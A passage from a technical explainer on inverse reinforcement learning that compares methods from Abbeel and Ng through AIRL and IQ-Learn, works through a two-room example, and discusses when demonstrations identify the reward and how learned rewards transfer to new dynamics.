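In the two rooms, let the features be "in A" and "in B". A demonstrator who starts in A and always goes to B has totals of (1, 9). If the first policy stays in A forever, its totals are (10, 0), and step 2 produces weights that penalise A and reward B by equal amounts. The best policy for these weights goes to B and matches the demonstrator's totals exactly, so the search ends. The weights correct the first policy's error, but they need not equal the demonstrator's weights.

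Abbeel and Ng also proved how many recordings are enough. To come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to have

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ)

The guarantee requires about 12,000 demonstration runs with 10 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 in returns that cannot exceed 10, and 95% confidence. This number covers the worst case, so a real task may need far fewer. If the features miss part of the true reward, the loss grows only in proportion to the part they miss.

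An imperfect demonstrator exposes a gap in this approach. Take one who chooses B only 71.1% of the time, from either room. Starting in A, their totals are 3.6 in A and 6.4 in B. Only a constant reward makes this behaviour optimal, so a search for a reward that separates the demonstrator from all other policies comes back with a margin of zero. (*Maximum margin planning*, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006, allows some slack for this case. As *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of Stanford lecture notes, explains, it also demands a wider margin over policies that behave very differently from the demonstrator.)

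Feature matching still returns a policy for the 71.1% demonstrator. One solution makes a single random choice at the start of the run, going to B for good with probability 71.1% and otherwise staying in A for good. The expected totals are exactly 3.6 and 6.4, but no single run resembles the demonstrator, who keeps wandering between the rooms. Just as many rewards share the same best policy, many policies share the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing among them.

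### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir's answer, in 2007, was to keep all the candidates and weigh them. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability for each reward before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with the recorded choices:

p(r | demonstrations) ∝ p(r) × Π e^Q_r(s,a) / Σ_a′ e^Q_r(s,a′)

The product runs over the recorded steps. Q_r(s, a) is the return under reward r from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Since nobody can list every possible reward, a program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample them in proportion to their posterior probability.

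Suppose there are only three candidate rewards for the two rooms: B is better by 1, the rooms are equal, or A is better by 1. All three start out equally probable, and a demonstrator then goes to B seven times out of ten. The posterior probabilities are about 68%, 30% and 2%. Ten choices nearly rule out the reward that favors A, but leave doubt about whether the demonstrator has any preference. These probabilities show a designer where the learned reward is uncertain, which a method that returns a single reward does not.

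When several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. For example, if the candidate rewards for B and A include (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), the observed choices are equally likely under all three, so their relative probabilities never change. Ng and Russell's method also contains an implicit prior. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the method's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates on rewards near zero.

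The Bayesian approach requires a lot of computation because computing Q_r for each candidate reward means solving the planning problem again with known dynamics. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as ones with a small number of discrete states.

The formula for choices can also give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to work. One leaves home to the left, and the other two leave to the right and divide later. Turning left and turning right have the same best outcome, so the formula gives each a probability of a half. The left-hand route then gets 50% of the trips and the other two get 25% each, although the driver has no reason to prefer the left-hand route. The percentages can differ on the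 way home, when the driver reaches the junctions in the opposite order.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the feature totals as a constraint and asked which distribution over whole runs to choose among all those that meet it. They chose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is the most evenly spread. It adds no preference between runs beyond what matching the features requires. When the dynamics are deterministic, this distribution has the form

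P(run) = e^(θ · f(run)) / Z(θ)

where f(run) is the run's feature totals, θ is a list of weights and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Runs with the same weighted total are equally probable, so the three routes to work get a third each. An extra unit of weighted total makes a run about 2.7 times as likely.

A reward can be derived from a problem about spreading probability evenly. Gleave and Toyer explain how using Lagrange multipliers, the standard way of maximising something under constraints. Each feature has one constraint, and each constraint has a multiplier that measures how strongly the solution has to be pulled away from perfect evenness to meet it. These multipliers are the reward weights θ.

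To find θ, a program maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, is remarkably simple:

∇L(θ) = demonstrator's feature counts − policy's expected feature counts

If the demonstrator spends more time on motorways than the current policy does, the weight on motorways goes up. At the maximum, the policy's feature counts equal the demonstrator's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to it. In each round, a backward pass through the dynamics computes the policy for the current weights, a forward pass computes how often that policy visits each state, and the update moves the weights along the gradient.

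For the 71.1% demonstrator, the method starts with a reward of 0 in both rooms. The policy then picks B half the time, and its expected totals are 5.5 in A and 4.5 in B. The demonstrator's totals are 3.6 and 6.4, so the gradient is −1.9 for A and +1.9 for B. Each update lowers A's reward and raises B's by the same amount, until the policy also picks B 71.1% of the time, at rewards of −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The true rewards are 0 and 1, so the method has recovered the correct difference between the rewards, but their absolute level is arbitrary.

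When the environment is random, the entropy of a whole run includes the randomness of the transitions, so a method that maximises it tends to favour actions with uncertain outcomes, even risky ones. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation in 2008 and replaced it in 2010 with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent has observed so far. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy whenever transitions are random. The 2008 and 2010 versions are equivalent when transitions are deterministic.

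The solution with causal entropy is the soft-optimal demonstrator:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s,a)

π(a | s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first sum is over next states and the second is over actions. V is slightly higher than the value of the best action because having several good options adds to V. This corrects the route problem, since the right turn leads to two good routes and its value rises just enough for two-thirds of the trips to take it.

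### What 71.1% reveals

With these equations the two-room reward can be worked out by hand. The ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q values, so in room A

ln(0.711 / 0.289) = 0.9 = Q(A, move) − Q(A, stay)

If the reward depends only on the room, both actions earn the same reward now and differ only in where they lead. The right-hand side is therefore γ(V(B) − V(A)). Both rooms also offer the same two destinations, so their values differ only by the reward of the room itself, and V(B) − V(A) = r(B) − r(A). With γ = 0.9,

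r(B) − r(A) = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

which is the true difference.

The inferred reward difference depends on the discount factor γ, which the recordings don't include. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.5 gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 from the same choices, and that answer reproduces the 71.1% just as exactly. The calculation also assumes a particular level of noise. If the demonstrator responds only half as strongly to differences in value, the same percentage implies a reward difference of 2 with the original γ.

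A demonstrator who always chooses B provides less information about the reward. The observed log-odds of choosing B are infinite, so a reward difference of 5 fits better than 1, and 50 fits better still. The behaviour shows the sign of the difference but not its size, unless a prior or a limit stops the estimate from growing. Occasional mistakes are useful to this method because it assumes that mistakes are more common when they lose less reward.

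### The same model in economics

Economists had been fitting this model since the 1980s. In 1987 John Rust studied how the maintenance superintendent of a bus company decided when to replace engines, and inferred the costs that would explain his timing. Rust's method belongs to a family called dynamic discrete choice.

In these models the decision-maker never makes a mistake. At each step, every action a has a reward r(s, a) plus a private shock ε(a), which the decision-maker can see and the analyst can't. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, because the mathematics then becomes simple. The probability that action a comes out on top is

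e^Q(s,a) / Σ_a′ e^Q(s,a′)

and if the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best option is ln Σ e^Q(s,a). These are the formulas for π and V above.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts are equivalent. Given the same reward and discount factor, the account with Gumbel shocks of unit scale and mean zero and the account with an entropy bonus of weight 1 lead to the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded runs. An analyst therefore could not determine which account is true from any number of such recordings.

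But the choice of account affects how the inferred reward should be used. Suppose a person goes to room A 28.9% of the time. If those visits are lapses, a robot trained on the reward improves on the person by always going to B. If the person went to A to fetch something, the robot misses visits that were worth making, because the shocks that prompted them are not part of r. The designer has to decide which account applies from knowledge of the task.

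Because of the equivalence, algorithms from either field can also be used in the other. Rust's nested fixed-point method solves the equations for V again for each trial reward, much as Ziebart's backward pass does. In 1993, Hotz and Miller reduced the computation by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data, then using them to calculate the long-run totals of the features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that these steps are needed only once if the reward is a weighted sum of features. However, noise in the estimated probabilities carries over into the reward.

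### Adversarial methods

By the 2010s, researchers wanted to use neural networks as reward functions for robots with continuous movements, but solving the whole environment at each reward update was infeasible. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) kept the maximum-entropy gradient but estimated the policy's term from sampled runs, reweighted to correct for a policy that was not yet optimal. It only partly optimized the policy between reward updates.

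In the same year Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains a second network, the discriminator D, to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair of state and action came from the demonstrations. Two updates alternate:

1. Run the current policy, and train the discriminator to separate the resulting pairs from the demonstrator's.
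2. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator.

Formally, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

E_demo[ln D(s, a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where E_demo and E_π are averages over the demonstrator's pairs and the policy's, H(π) is the causal entropy and λ is its weight. For a fixed policy the best discriminator is

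D(s, a) = d_demo(s, a) / (d_demo(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where each d is the share of discounted time spent on that pair. Consider a discriminator that sees only the room. The 71.1% demonstrator spends 64% of discounted time in B, and a coin-flipping policy spends 45% there. The discriminator's output is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.45), about 0.59, in B and about 0.40 in A, so the policy earns more by visiting B more often. Once the shares are equal, the output is 0.5 in both rooms.

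When GAIL finishes training, its discriminator scores every state-action pair 0.5, which can't be used to train another agent. The earlier scores can't either, because they only corrected earlier policies. GAIL therefore produces a policy but not a reusable reward function. It doesn't need a formula for the dynamics, but it does need an environment or simulator in which to run the policy many times.

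Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, in 2018 to leave a usable reward behind. They gave the discriminator a fixed internal structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D(s, a, s′) = e^f(s,a,s′) / (e^f(s,a,s′) + π(a | s))

The network g is the reward model, and h is meant to represent the long-run value of being in a state, to keep that value out of g. The term γh(s′) − h(s) is potential-based shaping, which changes the reward without changing the best policy. Since π(a | s) is already known, the discriminator learns only g and h. The policy trains on ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a | s), or f plus a bonus for acting randomly.

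When the policy has matched the demonstrator, D is again 0.5. This time that carries information, because it requires e^f to equal π(a | s). In the two rooms, f must equal ln 0.711 = −0.341 for any step to B and ln 0.289 = −1.241 for any step to A. If g depends only on the room, the two steps out of B give

g(B) + 0.9h(B) − h(B) = −0.341

g(B) + 0.9h(A) − h(B) = −1.241

Subtracting the second from the first gives h(B) − h(A) = 1. The step from A to B has the same f as the step that stays in B, and equating them gives g(B) − g(A) = 1. AIRL therefore gives the same difference as the hand calculation, and g can be kept when the discriminator and the policy are discarded.

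Fu, Luo and Levine tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. After they disabled two of its legs, the GAIL policy failed completely, while an agent trained on AIRL's reward learned a new way to crawl. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a separate reward can be used to train a new policy when the dynamics change. Their proof that g recovers the reward covers only deterministic dynamics and rewards that depend on the state alone.

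### IQ-Learn: values first, reward afterwards

Training two networks against each other is often unstable. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, gets by with one. It relies on the fact that the soft-optimal equations also work backwards. Given any table of Q values, V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s,a), and the reward that would produce those values is

r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

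Each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so a program can search over Q and calculate the reward at the end. The policy is e^(Q−V), so computing it requires no separate round of reinforcement learning.

In the two rooms, the soft-optimal values for the true reward are V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 13.41. Moving from A to B has a Q value of 12.07, and subtracting 0.9 × 13.41 leaves a reward of 0. Staying in B has a Q value of 13.07, so the same subtraction leaves a reward of 1.

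IQ-Learn raises the implied reward on the demonstrator's steps relative to what the policy would receive, while penalizing large rewards. It can calculate the policy's side without simulation, because the policy's implied rewards and entropy bonuses along a run add up to the value of the starting state. IQ-Learn can therefore work from a fixed set of recordings, as long as they include the state that follows each step.

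The choices determine only the differences between Q values within a state. The levels depend on the penalty and on how the recorded states connect. The recordings provide no information about Q in states the demonstrator never visited, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the same weakness for GAIL. A neural network will still output a value for such a state, and the formula will turn that value into a precise-looking reward.

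### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

For someone choosing a method now, the practical differences are these:

| Method | Output | Assumption about the demonstrator | What it needs of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme | One reward | Optimal in every state | Known probabilities |
| Feature matching | One or more policies | Pursues a weighted sum of known features, perhaps imperfectly | A model or simulator for training policies |
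| Bayesian inference | A distribution over rewards | Better actions are likelier | Known probabilities, solved again for each candidate |
| Maximum entropy | A reward and its policy | Soft-optimal | Known probabilities, or a simulator in the neural versions |
| GAIL | A policy | Worth copying | An environment or simulator |
| AIRL | A reward and a policy | Soft-optimal | An environment or simulator |
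| IQ-Learn | Q values, which give a policy and a reward | Soft-optimal | Recorded next states |

Where a method needs a simulator and none exists, a learned dynamics model can stand in for it.

The maximum-entropy model has lasted best. Gleave and Toyer called its causal version the most popular formulation in 2022, and AIRL and IQ-Learn are newer ways of fitting the same soft-optimal demonstrator. Its applications have grown, most visibly in route choice. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward with 22 features to recorded trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested it on 7,403 other trips. Given the start and end of a trip, their model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered. The fastest route matched 72.4%, and a model with the Bayesian method's formula for choices matched 77.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences,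 and the choice of formula added little. By 2024 Barnes and colleagues were fitting a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the largest known published application and reports a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality.

AIRL is also still used, often in settings that meet the conditions of its proof. In 2023, Zhao and Liang applied it to taxi trips in Shanghai. A road network is nearly deterministic, because a driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. In 2026, Lee, Sudhir and Wang used it to study readers of serialised fiction, with the text of each chapter as part of the state. There the reward depends on the action, because reading on takes time and money. They worked around this by assuming that a reader who quits receives a reward of exactly 0 from then on, which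 gave the other rewards a fixed reference point.

Zhu and colleagues recommend the linear programme for neuroscience and psychology, where researchers are starting to use inferred rewards to explain animal and human behaviour. Later experiments in these fields may depend on getting the same answer each time. They say that only experts in convex optimisation have been able to use the method so far, because setting up the solver is laborious and error-prone. They therefore published code that does the setup.

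Much of the newest work tries to infer rewards from fixed recordings when transitions are random. Each recorded step shows only one next state, but the formula for r̂ needs the average over all possible next states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. A correct Q uses the average, 5, so it misses every recorded outcome by 5 (before discounting). A program that minimises the squared error would distort the values to reduce this harmless mismatch. GLADIUS, a method that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain published in 2025, trains a second network to predict the average and uses the prediction to subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. Like the study of fiction readers, it must assume the reward for one action in each state to work out the rest.

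## What demonstrations can and cannot settle about the reward

In the two-room example, the hand calculation and AIRL recovered the true reward difference only because both assumed that the reward depends on the room and not on the action. Without that assumption, many rewards explain the same choices equally well, even if the learner has unlimited recordings and knows the dynamics exactly. These rewards make up the feasible set, which a short theorem describes completely for a soft-optimal demonstrator.

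### The shaping theorem

Rearranging the soft-optimal equations gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Long enough recordings determine π, and the dynamics supply P, but the data do not determine V. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

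The theorem follows. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment exactly when some function Φ of the state satisfies

r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

This difference is potential-based shaping, averaged over the next state. Writing the formula for r once for each reward and subtracting proves one direction of the theorem. The policies are the same, so the logarithms cancel, leaving the right-hand side with Φ = V₁ − V₂. For the other direction, if Q and V solve the soft-optimal equations for reward r₂, then Q(s, a) + Φ(s) and V(s) + Φ(s) solve the equations for reward r₁, because the terms in Φ(s′) cancel. The policy depends only on Q − V, which is unchanged, so both rewards give the same policy.

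Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping never changes the best policy. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002, for the economists' version of the model, that behaviour determines the reward essentially up to shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), extended the result to continuous states and actions. They also allow for situations that the demonstrator never encounters, where the reward can be anything. If the demonstrator always takes the best action, the feasible set is larger still, because the choices then supply only inequalities, each showing that the chosen action is at least as good as an alternative.

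### A rival reward for the two rooms

The simplest member of the feasible set comes from setting V to zero everywhere, which leaves

r̂(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

For the demonstrator who chooses B 71.1% of the time, this reward is −0.34 for the action that leads to B and −1.24 for the other. It describes someone who has no interest in either room but likes the actions "move" in A and "stay" in B. It would also fit a demonstrator who cares only about the next reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

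This reward is safe to use if the goal is only to copy the behaviour in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proved that a policy that is optimal for ln π in that environment is also optimal for the true reward. In the two rooms, the optimal policy under both rewards is to go to B and stay there.

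Suppose the actions swap their effects, so that "stay" takes the agent to the other room and "move" leaves it where it is. A soft-optimal agent with the true reward adapts and still chooses B 71.1% of the time. With the rival reward, V is zero whatever the dynamics are, because the exponentials of ln π add up to 1 in every state. The agent therefore repeats the recorded action probabilities. It takes "move" in A and "stay" in B 71.1% of the time, and both now lead to A, so it is in B only 28.9% of the time. Starting from A, its true return is 2.6 instead of 6.4. An agent that simply maximises the rival reward does worse, since it takes "move" in A forever and its true return is 0.

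For "move" in A, the rival reward of −0.34 is the true reward of 0, minus V(A) = 12.41, plus 0.9 × 13.41 for arriving in B. After the swap, "move" no longer takes the agent to B, but its reward still includes the credit for arriving there. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee holds in every environment only if the shaping term uses the next state that actually occurs, and here it still uses the old one.

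Some people use inverse reinforcement learning because they expect the dynamics to change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tax on financial transactions in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The tax's effect depends on how traders will behave under rules that nobody has yet observed, so an economist needs to know their preferences, not just their past trades. A robotics team that collects demonstrations on a test track and then drives on city streets has the same problem.

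### Fixing one action's reward by assumption

Economists usually remedy this by assuming the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor action was replacing the engine, and the analyst took the replacement cost as given. Kang presents Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this assumption is enough to determine every other reward. Because the anchor action's reward is known, V is the only unknown in the formula for r, so the formula determines V. The other rewards can then be calculated from V.

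In the two rooms, let "stay" be the anchor, and suppose the analyst knows that its reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. When in A, the demonstrator stays 28.9% of the time, so V(A) = 1.24 + 0.9V(A), which gives V(A) = 12.41. Similarly, V(B) = 1 + 0.34 + 0.9V(B), which gives V(B) = 13.41. The reward for moving from A is then −0.34 + 12.41 − 0.9 × 13.41 = 0, and the same calculation gives 1 for moving from B. Both are correct.

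Often the analyst doesn't know the anchor's reward and sets it to zero everywhere. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right as long as the dynamics stay the same. In the two rooms, setting the reward for staying to 0 makes V(B) only 3.41, and the inferred reward becomes 9 for moving from A to B and −9 for moving back. The table compares the three rewards, using the agent's names for the actions regardless of their effects.

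| Reward | "Stay" in A | "Move" in A | "Stay" in B | "Move" in B | Time in B, original | Time in B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| ln π | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 | 71.1% | 28.9% |
| Anchored at 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | 71.1% | Almost 0% |

All three fit the recordings perfectly. After the swap, the anchored reward gives the agent 9 each time it takes "move" and stays in A. An anchor is therefore a factual claim about the reward whenever someone plans to use the result under new dynamics, and no one can check that claim from the recordings.

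### Rewards that depend only on the state

The other common assumption, that the reward doesn't depend on the action, rules out both wrong rewards in the table. Whether it leaves only one candidate depends on the dynamics. Adding a shaping term keeps the reward independent of the action only if the expected Φ of the next state is the same for every action. In the two rooms, one action leads to A and the other to B, so Φ must be equal in A and B, and the reward is unique up to a constant.

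The assumption is partly testable. If the reward depends only on the room, the log-odds of choosing B are 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) from either room, so the demonstrator must choose B equally often from both. Someone who chooses B 71% of the time from A but 90% of the time from B does not have a reward of this kind, and perhaps dislikes going through the door. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because a person with the rival reward would also choose B equally often from both rooms, 71.1% of the time, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that they like B.

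Many real rewards depend on the action, because actions use fuel, money or effort. A state-only reward model has to assign the resulting penalties to states.

### The four conditions behind AIRL

AIRL seems to avoid these assumptions by learning how to split its score into a reward g and a shaping term h. Kang's analysis shows that it needs them and more. At best, its training determines the total score, ln π, which an analyst can also get by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action. Turning that into a reward takes four conditions:

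- **The reward depends only on the state.** If g can also depend on the action, then any h whatever has a matching g that gives the same total, and the ambiguity returns in full.
- **The dynamics are deterministic.** The score includes h at the next state that occurred, but its target, ln π, doesn't vary with chance. When transitions are random, there may be no g and h that match it. One variant, by Zhan, Wu and colleagues, replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned dynamics model, which makes a match possible. The match is still unique only if the available actions lead to different enough mixtures of next states.
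- **The states are sufficiently connected.** Draw a link between two states whenever the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The links must join all the states together, and every state must be reachable in one step from somewhere.
- **Training finishes exactly.** The policy must match the demonstrator and the discriminator must be the best possible one. Otherwise the score describes an unfinished contest between the two networks.

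A chessboard example shows what the third condition excludes. Suppose a piece must move to an adjacent square at every step. It then lands on a black square every second step whatever it does, so a bonus for black squares adds the same amount to every run from a given start, and no demonstration can reveal it. The condition fails here because the links never join black squares to white ones. If a new version of the game allows the piece to wait, an agent with the wrong bonus may stay on a black square forever.

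The two rooms meet the first three conditions, which is why AIRL gave the right answer there. A road network roughly meets the second, but fuel and tolls can violate the first. Nobody can expect to meet the fourth exactly with neural networks, and the proof does not cover conditions that hold only approximately.

### Demonstrations under several dynamics

A second environment can replace assumptions with evidence. If the same person, with the same reward, also demonstrates in the swapped building, the formula for r applies to both sets of recordings, with separate values for each:

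ln π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) = ln π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

This is a set of linear equations, one for each state and action. The two buildings give four equations, and their only solution, up to a constant, has V(B) − V(A) = 1 in both buildings. Substituting that into the formula recovers the true reward, with no assumption about whether it depends on the action.

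Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that an analyst can run before collecting any demonstrations. The test uses a matrix with one block of rows for each action a. Each block places I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are that action's transition tables in the two environments. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank for the two buildings is 3, as required.

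The environments can also have the same dynamics if the demonstrators discount the future differently. A demonstrator with γ = 0.5 would choose B 62.2% of the time under the true reward and 71.1% under the rival reward. The rival's figure is the same for any γ, so one patient and one impatient demonstrator are enough to tell the two rewards apart. The analyst has to know both discount factors, and people don't usually report theirs.

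In simulations, two environments were often enough to satisfy the rank condition. They did so in all 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and in two versions of a 100-square grid where the agent's moves went astray with probability parameters of 0.2 and 0.4. These tests used exact transition tables. Because small errors can change the rank, Rolland and colleagues also worked out how large a margin the test needs when the tables are only estimated.

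Some rewards cannot be fully determined from demonstrations, however many environments the analyst adds. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for sunny days, and no action affects the weather. Every policy then collects the same expected bonus, so nobody's choices reveal its size. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever some part of the state changes independently of both the actions and the rest of the state.

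Despite this negative result, a reward that is only partly recovered can still be useful. A wrong bonus for sunshine, for example, does no harm unless the agent can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues derived a weaker condition for using a reward in a third environment. It holds if demonstrations from that environment would add nothing to what the first two already reveal. In a model of how firms invest, with random productivity shocks, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full recovery. The recovered reward still led to the best policy in a third version whose shocks were at least 15 times as large. In a grid with wind, demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough to plan for new patterns, although they left the reward undetermined.

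Prior knowledge of the reward's form also helps. In the investment model, two environments were enough to determine the reward exactly when the analyst knew it was a weighted sum of three quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment).

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to alter, the team can choose the environments where a demonstration would reveal most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a rule for this choice. For each candidate environment, the method calculates how much the soft-optimal policy would change if the reward changed in a given direction. It then selects an environment for the next demonstration where the policy is sensitive to the directions that earlier demonstrations left most uncertain. Because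 the calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, the method starts by going through the environments in turn.

After this warm-up, the guaranteed worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the set of available environments. An environment outside that set may bring a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove.

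Villin and colleagues tested the rule on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals. Without the warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a fixed rotation through the mazes with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes, where walls block every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly through the rest of such a maze, which shows that none of those squares is worth more than another.

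In another test, each method learned from 100 demonstrations in a varied set of ten environments, and Villin and colleagues then measured the largest loss over 1,000 new ones:

| Method | Largest loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 0.13 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 0.14 |
| Fixed rotation | 0.20 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 0.20 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 0.24 |

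The last two rows matter most for someone with a single set of demonstrations. The reward learned in one environment transferred slightly worse than a copied policy, even though better transfer is the usual reason for learning a reward. The learned reward transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. However, these were small artificial problems with programmed demonstrators whose noise level the learner knew, and the rewards were weighted sums of known features.

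### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Sampling error remains even after an analyst resolves the ambiguity, for instance with an anchor. The natural procedure is to estimate the reward from the demonstrations, hold it fixed and plan with it in the new environment. If the fitted values do not quite satisfy the equations for the old environment, the error goes directly into the reward used for planning.

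*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) solves the equations for both environments at once. The terms for the new environment feed back into the fit for the old one, and to a first approximation the leftover error cancels. Errors in the estimated transitions remain, and the joint problem is larger, so the method won't perform best on every dataset.

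The comparison used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The demonstrations came from the original simulator, but the new policy had to work in a version with altered dynamics. The anchor was the option of giving no treatment. With 2,500 demonstration episodes and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the altered version, the joint method cut the average squared error in the states' values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the loss from following the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

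A policy depends on how the actions in a state compare, so an error that raises all their values by the same amount doesn't affect it. This probably explains much of the gap. The joint method is worthwhile for a hospital that needs to predict how well patients will do under a policy, but less so for one that only needs the policy. Neither procedure checks the anchor, and errors in the estimates for no treatment spread to every other reward because the calculation measures each treatment against no treatment.

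### Choosing one reward from the feasible set

A designer with no further demonstrations and no trustworthy assumptions still has to choose a reward from the feasible set. Most methods use whichever one their algorithm happens to find, which works only if it is close enough to the true reward.

An average seems a fairer choice. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss over a set of rewards is the best policy for the average reward. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli calculated this average for the feasible set, limiting the set's size so that the average exists. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, every feasible reward is ln π plus a shaping term. The shaping terms are spread evenly around zero, so they cancel and the average is ln π, the rival reward from the two-room example.

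The average reward therefore rewards an agent for repeating the recorded actions. Lazzati and Metelli illustrated this on a ten-by-ten grid by reversing the direction of the arrow actions in the new environment. The resulting policies still favored the demonstrator's actions. That is reasonable if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, as a dancer might, but not if they were trying to get somewhere.

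Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose the more cautious rule of choosing the policy whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. Suppose the only candidates in the swapped building are the true reward and ln π. Starting from A, an agent that always goes to B loses nothing under the true reward and 9 under ln π, while one that always goes to A does the reverse. The two losses add up to 9 for any policy, so the largest loss is smallest when the agent tosses a coin at every step and loses 4.5 under either reward.

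The 4.5 is useful even though a coin toss is a poor policy. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. It is 0 for copying the behaviour in the original building, where both candidates agree. In the swapped building it is half of what is at stake, so the designer should get more evidence before using the reward. The number is often hard to calculate in larger problems.

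*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by least squares and bounds the error of estimating it from a finite recording. This makes the result reproducible. But the bound limits only how far the estimate is from the selected reward, which may differ from the true one.

### When the demonstrator makes systematic mistakes

The analysis so far assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, whose mistakes are random. Real people also have false beliefs, forget things and plan only a few steps ahead, and the resulting mistakes do not average out.

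Suppose nobody has told the demonstrator that the actions have swapped. Out of habit, they take "move" in A and "stay" in B 71.1% of the time, so they spend most of their time in A. An analyst who knows the true dynamics and assumes a state-only reward concludes that A is better than B by 1, when in fact B is better than A by 1. More recordings only make the analyst more confident in this wrong conclusion.

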